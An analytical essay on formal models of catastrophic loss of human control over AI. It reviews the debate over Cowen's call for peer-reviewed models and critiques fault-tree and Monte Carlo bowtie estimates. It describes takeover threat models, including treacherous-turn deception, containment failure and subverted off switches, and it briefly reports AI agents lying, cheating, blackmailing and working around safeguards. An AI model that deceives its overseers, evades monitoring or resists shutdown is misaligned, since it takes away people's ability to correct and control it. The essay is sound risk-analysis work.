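# Formal models of catastrophic loss of control over AI: what has been published under peer review, and what a credible model would need to show

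## The demand for a published model, and the replies to it

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Many AI researchers, including some who run leading companies, think this could happen and could kill everyone. Others think the fear rests on little more than stories. Since 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has urged people who fear such a catastrophe to write their reasoning as formal models and publish it in scientific journals, as climate scientists do. Engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and economists have built some models of this kind, which differ a great deal in how much they establish.

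Writers use "loss of control" to mean different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews 130 works. Some of the definitions in those works cover any loss of reliable oversight, including failures that today's systems already produce. Others apply only when no clear path back remains, or only to superintelligent machines. The Playbook draws twelve concrete scenarios from these works and compares them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). It then distinguishes three bands. A "deviation" does some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is human extinction. A world in which people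 live on permanently under systems they cannot correct fits neither of the upper two bands, even though surveys of AI researchers ask about that outcome alongside extinction.

People can lose control of AI suddenly, when a system takes access that nobody gave it, or gradually, as companies and governments hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Apollo Research makes a related distinction between an AI-led path, in which systems exploit weaknesses to widen their own permissions, and a human-led path, in which people deliberately put capable systems in charge of high-stakes work. Both paths can occur together. A model of sudden loss may not apply at all to gradual loss, so it matters which one an author is modeling.

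A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, written as mathematics or code, from which conclusions follow in a way others can check. It often produces a conditional result, meaning a conclusion that holds if the assumptions do, with no estimate of how probable they are. For example, someone might prove that every machine of a certain kind would resist being switched off, without showing how likely anyone is to build one. Peer review is the examination of a paper by independent specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review or without it. Much AI research circulates as preprints, so a published AI paper is less likely to have been peer reviewed than a published paper in most other sciences.

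### What Cowen asked for

The challenge began with a paper from the spring of 2023, in which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. Hendrycks also put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. In an April 2023 blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why nobody had applied them to the evolution of AIs.

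He wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that AIs will evolve to please people, at least in the early days, because people copy and recommend the AIs that please them. The second is that people can hold AIs to what economists call principal-agent contracts, in which one party (the principal) sets the terms on which another (the agent) does work that the principal cannot fully watch. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in theory get the best possible result, for instance by letting the agent keep everything it earns above a fixed fee, so that only the agent loses by slacking. If the agent dislikes risk, it will want some insurance, which weakens its incentive to work, and it will slack somewhat. An AI that did no work at all would attract no further investment, and selection would eliminate it.

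This is the most useful form of the challenge because someone could carry it out, though the answer might not be reassuring. If users pick the AIs that please them and cannot tell which are honest, selection favours AIs that seem honest, whether or not they are. And a contract binds only while the principal can still withhold payment. Cowen partly concedes both points. He calls the long-run meaning of pleasing people "perhaps unclear", and he expects contracts to work "at least for some while". A modeller would have to work out when contracts would stop working, which is more or less the original question about loss of control.

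The following month, Cowen extended the complaint to the whole field on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom because of an uncertain risk. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes the key passages. Cowen said he had asked well-informed people whether there was any "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. He said that there are many models of COVID and climate change, which anyone can look at and dislike and which researchers test against data, but that for AI, after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done".

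Taken literally, that claim was wrong, because a journal had published a fault tree for AI catastrophe (a diagram that breaks the event into combinations of earlier failures) in 2017. A commenter under the forum post pointed to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises with probabilities, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment, the fit between what AIs aim at and what people want, first rises and then collapses once the AIs' skill at deception overtakes human oversight. That commenter thought the simulation was too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed.

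Most of the people Cowen was addressing never tried to produce a model. A blogger who later did, in *a basic economics style model of ai existential risk*, recalled the excuses that had first come to mind: that the verbal case seemed simple enough to need no model, that a modeller could get any answer, and that Cowen did not seem very open to persuasion.

In the year-end episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025), Cowen asked the worriers to go through peer review and no longer mentioned mathematics. He wanted them to build up a literature because that is how a field finds out which questions are critical. He argued that the burden of proof is theirs, since market prices do not support their view and superforecasters (people with strong records on forecasting questions) mostly disagree with them. His producer, Jeff Holmes, asked why anyone should bother with journals when the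 debate moves so fast online. Cowen replied that they should do both, publishing in journals and debating online. In climate research, for example, he said that refereeing had supported the case for warming from many directions but had shown the claim that its costs are rising to be much weaker. He had offered to referee papers for free and had told philanthropists to fund the project. He suspected that some key figures did not want the scrutiny.

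### Four demands, and two appeals to other people's judgement

Cowen tends to combine four requests that can be met separately: a formal model, data to test it, peer review, and a literature rather than single papers. A theorem can pass peer review without being tested against data. A forecasting model can have public code and data but no peer review, as the AI 2027 timeline model did. A philosopher can publish a purely verbal argument in a good journal, and Cowen admits that many of his own papers are strings of verbal arguments. A peer-reviewed verbal argument would meet the request Cowen made in 2025 but not the one he made in 2023.

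Each request also serves a different purpose. Writing a model down exposes its assumptions. Referees can catch a conclusion that does not follow or an objection that the author missed, but they cannot supply the chance that a safeguard fails if nobody knows it. A literature lets people approach the same question from different starting points and see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The request for data is the hardest to meet because no AI has yet taken over the world, so a model of that event can only be tested in parts and on a smaller scale.

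Cowen also offers evidence of his own, from markets and forecasters. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that people worried about AI mostly give him bullish investment advice, which is to buy Nvidia or options that pay off if the stock market rises steeply. They expect AI to transform the economy and see some chance that it kills everyone, but only the transformation matters to an investor. Six days later, in *Wednesday assorted links* (2026), Cowen linked to a counter-argument that if the only possible outcomes were lenders never being repaid and stocks soaring, nobody would lend at 5%, and interest rates on bonds would rise sharply.

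The counter-argument is good but limited. Interest rates at ordinary levels are evidence that investors as a whole do not expect either outcome soon. But they only bear on whether transformative AI is close, and Cowen's opponents could be wrong about the date and still right about what happens when it arrives. Also, an investor who has never thought about the question moves prices as much as one who has.

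Forecasts at least come with definitions and dates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The estimates for AI are closer to Cowen's view than to Hendrycks's, but a risk of up to 5% is still not reassuring. Tetlock usually tests forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford notes is not wholly satisfactory for a prediction of human extinction. The method is more promising for the smaller disasters, because there will be survivors to check the results.

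### No model does not mean no danger

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the best-known reply to Cowen's general attitude in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the starship was safe just because its arrival couldn't be modeled either.

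He then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have meant. One possibility is that things that kill all of humanity are so rare that only strong evidence should convince anyone to expect one. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But a more intelligent species of hominin has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Another possibility is that extinction is just one of a great many possible futures and so deserves only a small share of the probability. Alexander answers that anyone can shrink that share by inventing more scenarios, and that the scenarios need not be equally likely.

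All of this works against the inference from ignorance to safety, but much less well against the request for a model. Alexander quotes from a different post, in passages where Cowen does not ask for models but argues that no one can foresee the long-run effects of radical technologies. That view is hard to reconcile with the demand Cowen made soon afterwards. If no one can foresee such effects, it is hard to see what a model of them would be worth, except as a check on whether an argument is consistent. Alexander's own estimate, a 33% chance of extinction, needs support as much as Cowen's "distant possibility" does. He argues that a statement about which one knows nothing should get 50%. This treats two possibilities as equally likely just because there are two of them, which is the reasoning he rejected when Cowen applied it to a hundred possibilities.

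The lack of a published model therefore leaves the probability open. Cowen's position has some merit on the policy question of who should bear the burden of proof. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, grants that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to help. It adds that governments still have to set priorities, and gives alien invasion as an example of a risk they spend little time on.

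### Wars, false precision and the speed of science

Governments take some dangers seriously without an equation for the whole process. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether China and the United States will fight over Taiwan, so defence planners run wargames and ask specialists. Even the epidemic models that Cowen cites as examples were only partly mathematical. Equations can track people from susceptible to exposed to infectious to recovered, but predicting how the public will respond to an outbreak takes judgement, and much of the judgement about COVID was poor. It seems fair to ask for equations where somebody understands the mechanism and structured judgement elsewhere, with each clearly labelled.

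The comparison with war supports people worried about an AI takeover less than they might like. Specialists who judge the chance of a war can draw on centuries of wars and near misses, but those who judge the chance of an AI takeover have no such record, so their judgement has to replace both historical evidence and a formal model.

A commenter under the forum post argued the opposite, that modelling at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge" and worse than nothing. The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen himself invokes when he tells people to stop arguing themselves into fear of AI. There is a real danger that a modeller will multiply six guesses together and get a figure that looks precise, and that readers will remember the figure. But someone who makes the same six guesses in prose has just as much freedom in choosing them, and readers are less likely to notice. In a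 model, anyone can change a guess and see how much the answer changes. A model also doesn't have to produce a probability. Someone can prove a theorem with clearly stated conditions without claiming to know how likely those conditions are.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, makes the strongest argument that waiting for scientific consensus could take too long. She works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people who disagree can still settle on a verdict, and she argues that this makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and she estimates that a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. AI researchers may have less than eighty months to reach one. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools from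 early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, participants dropped out or switched tasks for fear of being assigned to the group without AI, so the trial design no longer worked.

That delay is a serious problem for experiments but a much smaller one for models, because a derivation stays valid when a new AI system comes out, although the numbers that go into it may become outdated. Cotra does not use the delay as a reason to drop scientific norms. She thinks that looser standards of evidence in policy would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation, and that researchers still have a chance of reaching consensus in time. She and Cowen do not differ much on the value of the process.

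### The charge that the argument cannot fail

Cowen complains that people who worry about AI catastrophe have not submitted their case to a test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and argue that no test could refute it. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the dispute. Their essay opens by remarking that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

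Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that predicts something about the weaker systems that already exist, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's good behaviour reveals little about what is inside it, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. The critics say that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book does list real misbehaviour, such as models blackmailing people or cheating on coding tasks, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it looks thoroughly human.

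This argument is not fully consistent. If the observed behaviour fits human drives better than alien ones, then observations do bear on the theory, and it is not unfalsifiable. The narrower complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares did not write down beforehand which observations would count against them still holds. In the discussion below the essay, a defender replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now proves little. That reply is logically consistent, but it would be more useful if it indicated how capable, since otherwise every year without such behaviour is compatible with the theory.

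Newer evidence has not settled the matter. By May 2026 Cotra could cite thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated and worked around safeguards to finish a task. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, but it also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who list reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, among the most plausible risks. Neither side had said how much of this behavior to expect, or what kind.

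One of their disagreements looks possible to model. Yudkowsky and Soares think people get a single try, because every method of control has to be in place before an AI becomes strong enough to defeat them, and nobody can rehearse what comes after. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to spend a long time in an intermediate range where, like Microsoft, they are too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect people to watch and make corrections during that time. Whether that helps depends on how fast systems pass through this range and how fast people notice and fix faults. If the faults stay hidden until the end of the range, the time spent in it hardly matters. With a model of these speeds, the two camps would at least know which quantity they disagree about.

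The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not taken a side when he joined the same dispute in October 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced a move into AI safety straight after winning a Fields Medal, was setting up the institute. Gowers cites the argument that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much.

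Gowers pictures the debate in layers: the arguments that jump to mind, the standard rejoinders to them, the rejoinders to those, and so on. He says he had been stuck on the first layer. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He had planned to build the essay around a paper by Andrew Critch and Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might cause extinction, but after reading Yudkowsky and Soares he made it mainly a reaction to their book. He stresses that he is too uncertain to argue for any particular position. His layers resemble what Cowen means by a literature, except that a newcomer currently has to assemble them from books, blogs and dinner conversations. Critch and Tsimerman's classification provides a list of distinct outcomes, which a modeller needs early on,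 but does not assign them probabilities.

### Why a survey is not a model

People who hear that no good model exists often point to what experts believe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so the worry is not limited to cranks and company executives.

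The survey still measures opinion. Two researchers who both answer 10% may be picturing different events in different decades. The survey doesn't record their reasoning, so nobody can change an assumption and see how the 10% changes, or find a step that fails. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of average opinion but doesn't improve the opinion itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Several modellers use experts' probabilities as inputs, in which case the model is whatever connects those inputs to the conclusion.

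### Six questions to put to a model

A work's headline number or theorem tends to obscure the details that determine whether it meets any of Cowen's demands. Answering six questions reveals most of those details.

1. What outcome does the model define? Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a single agent running loose on a rented server are different events, and a probability for one is no use for another.
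2. What do the authors derive, and what do they assume? If "the AI is misaligned and cannot be stopped" goes in as a premise, the catastrophe that comes out is not much of a discovery.
3. Where do the numbers come from? They may be measurements, estimates from a panel of specialists, or the author's own guesses. Some models contain no numbers at all, which is no fault in a theorem.
4. What did anyone compare with observations? It might be the whole model or one component, and the observations should be ones that the authors did not use to build it.
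5. Can other people rerun it? That takes the code or the full derivation, along with every input.
6. Where did referees examine it, if they did? It matters what kind of referees they were, since a specialist in decision theory can check a proof about rational agents without knowing whether any real AI system resembles one.

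## Fault trees: a 2017 journal model and a 2026 preprint that gives 12.8%

The 2017 model, which already existed when Cowen said there wasn't a single one, is a fault tree. The method comes from safety engineering, where analysts have used it on nuclear reactors since the 1970s. An analyst starts with the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to what would have to go wrong first. The levels of the tree are connected by gates. An AND gate means that everything on the level below has to happen, while an OR gate means that any one thing is enough.

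Suppose the top event is that an AI agent copies itself to an outside server (the numbers here are invented). This happens only if the agent tries (probability 0.1), the monitoring software misses the attempt (0.2), and the network block fails. An AND gate joins these three events, so their probabilities multiply. The block fails if someone has leaked a password (0.05) or if its software has a flaw (0.1), so these two events are joined by an OR gate. The probability that neither has happened is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the probability that the block fails is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. The top event then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.145, or about 0.3%.

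The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. If the flaw in the block also causes the monitor to miss attempts, every individual probability can stay the same while the result changes. The monitor still misses 20% of attempts, but half of those misses now happen when the block is open too. Both defences fail whenever the flaw is present (0.1) and occasionally through a leaked password (0.005). The top event now has a probability of about 1.05%, more than three times the earlier figure.

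An event tree works forward from an initial event through the safeguards that might still stop it. A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, with the top event in the middle. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the top event, and those on the right to limit the damage.

### ASI-PATH, the tree from 2017

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It appeared in the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, and Barrett and Baum thank two anonymous reviewers. Both authors worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They took the model's structure from earlier writing on the subject, especially the philosopher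 Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

1. An AI that repeatedly improves itself can in fact become superintelligent.
2. Someone builds a "seed AI" able to start that process.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
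5. The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The first three put the ASI in charge and the last three make it dangerous. Barrett and Baum explicitly assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. Loss of control, as most people use the phrase, is therefore one level below their top event. The tree covers both explosive self-improvement and self-improvement slow enough for people to intervene, but every path runs through a seed AI. It therefore omits the scenario in which people hand control to ordinary AI systems bit by bit.

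Several of the six conditions branch further. A seed AI might have a novel design, which could have human-level general intelligence or could be poor at most things but very good at AI research. It might instead be a copy of a human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. An AND gate joins these three steps. The largest branch covers human attempts to give the AI safe goals. It has three kinds of attempt, five ways for each to fail (nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else) and two periods in which the failure can occur, which gives thirty endpoints.

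Barrett and Baum could not decide how to label one gate in their fault tree, so they marked it "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI before its takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and a catch-all. If any one of these is enough for safety, the gate is an AND, because all four have to fail. But safety may need every one of them, since safe goals are not much use if they later drift. In that case a single failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. If each measure had a 50% chance of failing independently, safety would fail about 6% of the time with an AND gate and about 94% with an OR gate. The choice of gate therefore matters more than any plausible disagreement about the 50%.

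The reviewers seem to have missed an error in another gate. According to the text, containment fails if "takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails", but the next sentence restates this as requiring both that a seed AI takes off and that the resulting ASI is uncontained. Anyone coding the tree would soon have noticed the conflict. With a 50% chance of each failure, the first reading gives 75% and the second 25%. The second makes better sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained has not taken over anything.

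Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to the tree: boards that review risky research projects, encouragement for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows link each intervention to the failures it might affect, so a review board can have more influence over a large dedicated laboratory than over an AI emerging from the internet. The model assigns no probabilities to the failures or the interventions. Barrett and Baum thought that rigorous numbers would take much more research and left them for later. The peer-reviewed model therefore lists carefully what would have to go wrong and gives some of the logic connecting those failures, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

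### The same team supplies some numbers

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy put numbers on three of the six conditions in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, published in December 2017 in a special issue of the journal Informatica on superintelligence. They worked out what each position in a published dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would imply for the tree.

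Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI of middling intelligence works out that its values differ from ours, hides this, and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks that sustained deception is hard, and that such an AI would give itself away before it learned how. They also disagree about how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and about whether a superintelligence would keep its original goals or drift towards some universal set of values, which might or might not suit us. Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities of failure, then weighted them by how plausible they found each side.

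| Condition | Failure on Bostrom's view | Failure on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For containment, the weighted figure is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The other two weighted figures are 0.55 and 0.905, and the product of all three is about 0.25. Bostrom's arguments alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's alone give 0.1.

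These figures are three other researchers' estimates of what Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments imply. The researchers say they made the estimates "with little effort" and mainly for illustration. They also set the probabilities of the remaining three conditions to 1, including the condition that somebody builds a seed AI at all, though they say they think that probability is far below 1. If it were 0.1, the result would fall from 25% to 2.5%. They add that the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

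The estimate depends on whether the three disputes are treated as independent, a problem that is worse in the 2026 preprint. Averaging each row with equal weights and then multiplying gives 26%. This assumes that Bostrom's being right about deception is no evidence that he is right about values. If instead one man is right about everything, the answer is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%. The gap is small here because there are only three factors.

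The paper also includes a case in which confining an AI makes containment less likely to fail but could make unsafe goals more likely, because it cuts the AI off from the people whose values it is supposed to learn. An estimate that lowers the first probability but leaves the second unchanged will overstate how much confinement helps.

No refereed paper since then appears to have filled the tree with measured values or with probabilities from a structured panel of specialists. Baum himself moved away from calculating a total probability. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Baum (2024) lists six capabilities that might let AI systems take over: amplifying their own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He multiplies a probability of takeover that depends on these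 capabilities by a term for dangerous goals. He doesn't specify how the six combine, and warns that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He describes the model as "lightly structured" and too incomplete to quantify the risk fully, and uses it to compare the list with what language models of the time could do. He judged that they fell well short, but he was assessing GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Unlike ASI-PATH, the newer model also covers a gradual handover of the economy to AI systems that need not improve themselves.

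### How the preprint reaches 12.8%

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint posted in June without peer review, gives a full set of numbers for a bowtie whose top event is loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It describes itself as the first publicly available, fully quantified assessment of its kind. Gomez had already simulated the risk in *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control to AI*, a four-week course project in 2024 that weighed dangerous capabilities against protective measures. The preprint goes much further and prints every input in an appendix, so anyone can check it with a calculator.

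The left side of the bowtie has six threats. Each has a probability of arising and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. A threat leads to loss of control only if every barrier on its path fails, so the path is an AND gate. The preprint adds up the probabilities of the six paths.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
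| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 1.98% |
| Deception about its aims | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.70% |
| Values that people can no longer correct | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.49% |
| Subverted off switch | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.48% |

The last column adds up to about 12.4%. Adding the probabilities treats the threats as mutually exclusive, which is odd, since an AI that seeks power would also have good reason to deceive people and disable its off switch. An OR gate with independent paths gives 11.8%, so the simplification makes little difference at these sizes. The list also includes "weaponization of aligned AI", which makes up a fifth of the total. This is a little strange, because an aligned AI that does what a malicious person wants is terrible but still under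 human control.

To account for uncertainty, the method uses a triangular distribution for each input instead of a single number. Each distribution is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The chance that deception arises, for example, ranges from 0.15 to 0.30, with 0.20 most likely. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats. After 1,000 runs, the median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is above 12.4% because four of the threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it.

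### Why the interval is so narrow

The preprint's interval is only three percentage points wide because the model draws every input independently. That is suspiciously narrow for an unprecedented event over the next four decades. The preprint presents the narrowness as a sign of robustness, in contrast to the wide disagreement among experts, including a survey range of 10–80% for loss of control over superintelligent systems.

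This is easier to see in a simplified version with six threats, each equally likely to contribute 1% or 3% to the total. If a separate coin decides each contribution, the highs and lows mostly cancel. The total is 10%, 12% or 14% in 78% of runs, and is 6% or 18% only when all six coins agree, which happens in 2 runs out of 64. But if whatever made the estimator too pessimistic about one threat also made them too pessimistic about the others, one coin decides all six, and the total is 6% half the time and 18% the other half. The average is 12% and the uncertainty about each threat is the same in both cases, but with one coin the total is always 6 percentage points away from the average.

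The preprint's inputs seem strongly correlated across its six paths. Most of the threats and barriers depend on how hard it is to align a capable AI with what people want, and the numbers come from the same few sources. One barrier, "scalable alignment techniques", appears on three of the six paths with the same range each time. How well those techniques work is a single unknown, but the simulation as described draws every input independently, so in one run the techniques can work well against deception and badly against runaway self-improvement.

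Independent draws from the ranges in the appendix should give a 90% interval of roughly 11% to 15%, slightly wider than the one published in the abstract. If the six threat probabilities instead share their error completely, so that all of them fall at the same point in their ranges, and the barriers stay at their central values, the interval becomes 9.6% to 16.4%. If the barriers share the error too, it becomes 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the published interval. Complete sharing is too strong an assumption, but complete independence, which makes the result look precise, is no more realistic.

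The preprint's own sensitivity analysis, which changes inputs to see how far the output moves, supports this. Setting all six threat probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%. The appendix reproduces both figures to within rounding. Both are far outside the 90% interval, even though the inputs stay within the preprint's own ranges. Moving all the inputs together, including the barriers, gives results from about 4% to 30%. Running a million draws would locate the edges of the 90% interval more exactly but would not widen it.

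*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current models also assume their parameters are independent. It calls this "rarely justified", because an AI that is good at one step of a dangerous task tends to be good at the others. It explains that modellers keep making the assumption because the number of possible correlations grows quickly. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have forty-five. The left side of the bowtie has 23 inputs, and so 253 pairs, and nobody has data on any of them. It would probably be better to give a few underlying unknowns, such as the difficulty of alignment, their own distributions and let each one affect many inputs.

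### When the barriers fail together

Shared errors in the estimates widen the interval but leave its middle roughly unchanged, though the middle does shift if the barriers themselves tend to fail together.

The deception path has three barriers: training the AI to accept correction, tools for monitoring what goes on inside it, and alignment techniques. They fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, which the model multiplies to get 0.135. But a system that can fool the monitoring tools can presumably fake its way through the training too. In the worst case, the other two barriers fail whenever the most reliable one does, so all three fail together 45% of the time and the path contributes 9% to the total instead of 2.7%. Treating all six paths this way raises the total from 12.4% to about 38% without changing any number in the appendix.

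Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives the usual examples: two barriers that look separate may rely on one sensor, one power supply or one maintenance procedure. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that the barriers fail independently, and q_cc is the chance that something defeats both at once, then

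P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Two barriers that each fail once in a hundred uses should fail together once in ten thousand if they fail independently. If a common cause also disables both once in a thousand uses, the combined failure rate is about eleven times higher. This proportional increase is largest when the barriers are good. The bowtie's barriers fail so often that dependence can at most triple its result, but it could raise the risk estimate by a much larger factor for a company that argues its system is safe because three strong safeguards would all have to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques. The argument for combining several techniques is that none is safe enough alone, so it matters a great deal whether they would fail separately or for the same reasons.

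The preprint explicitly assumes that its barriers are independent and acknowledges that correlated failures could make the risk higher. But it wrongly interprets the slight right skew in its results as a sign of correlated failures, which the model doesn't include. The skew comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from their asymmetric ranges.

### An "expected severity" that does not mean what it seems to

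The right side of the bowtie shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with their own barriers and with severities between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. According to the abstract, the expected severity conditional on loss of control is only 1.85, and mitigation appears to work in most scenarios. A reader would conclude that losing control of AI is usually not very harmful.

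The stated formula does something else. It multiplies the probability of loss of control by the failure probabilities of a consequence's barriers, then by the severity, and adds up the six results. The 12.8% is already inside. Without it, the appendix values give the following:

0.225 × 8 + 0.275 × 7 + 0.225 × 8 + 0.39 × 9 + 0.2275 × 10 + 0.275 × 10 ≈ 14.1

If people do lose control, the figure is about 14, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Multiplying it by 0.128, the probability of losing control, gives 1.80. This is close to the published 1.85, so the published number must be an average over all futures, including the majority in which control is never lost.

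The expected total severity can exceed 10 because more than one of the consequences can occur. The six conditional probabilities add up to about 1.6, so loss of control causes about 1.6 of these disasters on average, with a mean severity of 8.7 each. If the consequences are independent, the chance that none of the six occurs is about 15%. The barriers reduce the harm by nearly three quarters, as stated in the preprint, but only compared with a case where loss of control always causes all six disasters.

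The interval for severity also looks too narrow. It extends about 6% either side of its median, while the interval for the probability of loss of control, one of its factors, extends about 12%. A product of independent quantities cannot vary proportionally less than one of its factors, so the simulation probably did not multiply them in each run as the text describes. A referee with the appendix would have caught the severity problem within half an hour, which gives some support to Cowen's side.

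### Agreement with the experts

The preprint compares its 12.8% with published expert estimates and treats the similarity as support for the model. But the model's inputs also came from experts. The appendix derives an 18% chance of power-seeking from a survey in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction. Its figure for the failure of alignment techniques rests partly on a median "p(doom)" of 10% and on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. The preprint thus uses estimates of the final outcome to set the probabilities of intermediate steps, then checks the product against estimates of the final outcome. If the surveyed experts are all wrong in the same direction, the model will be wrong with them, and its result will still be similar to their estimates.

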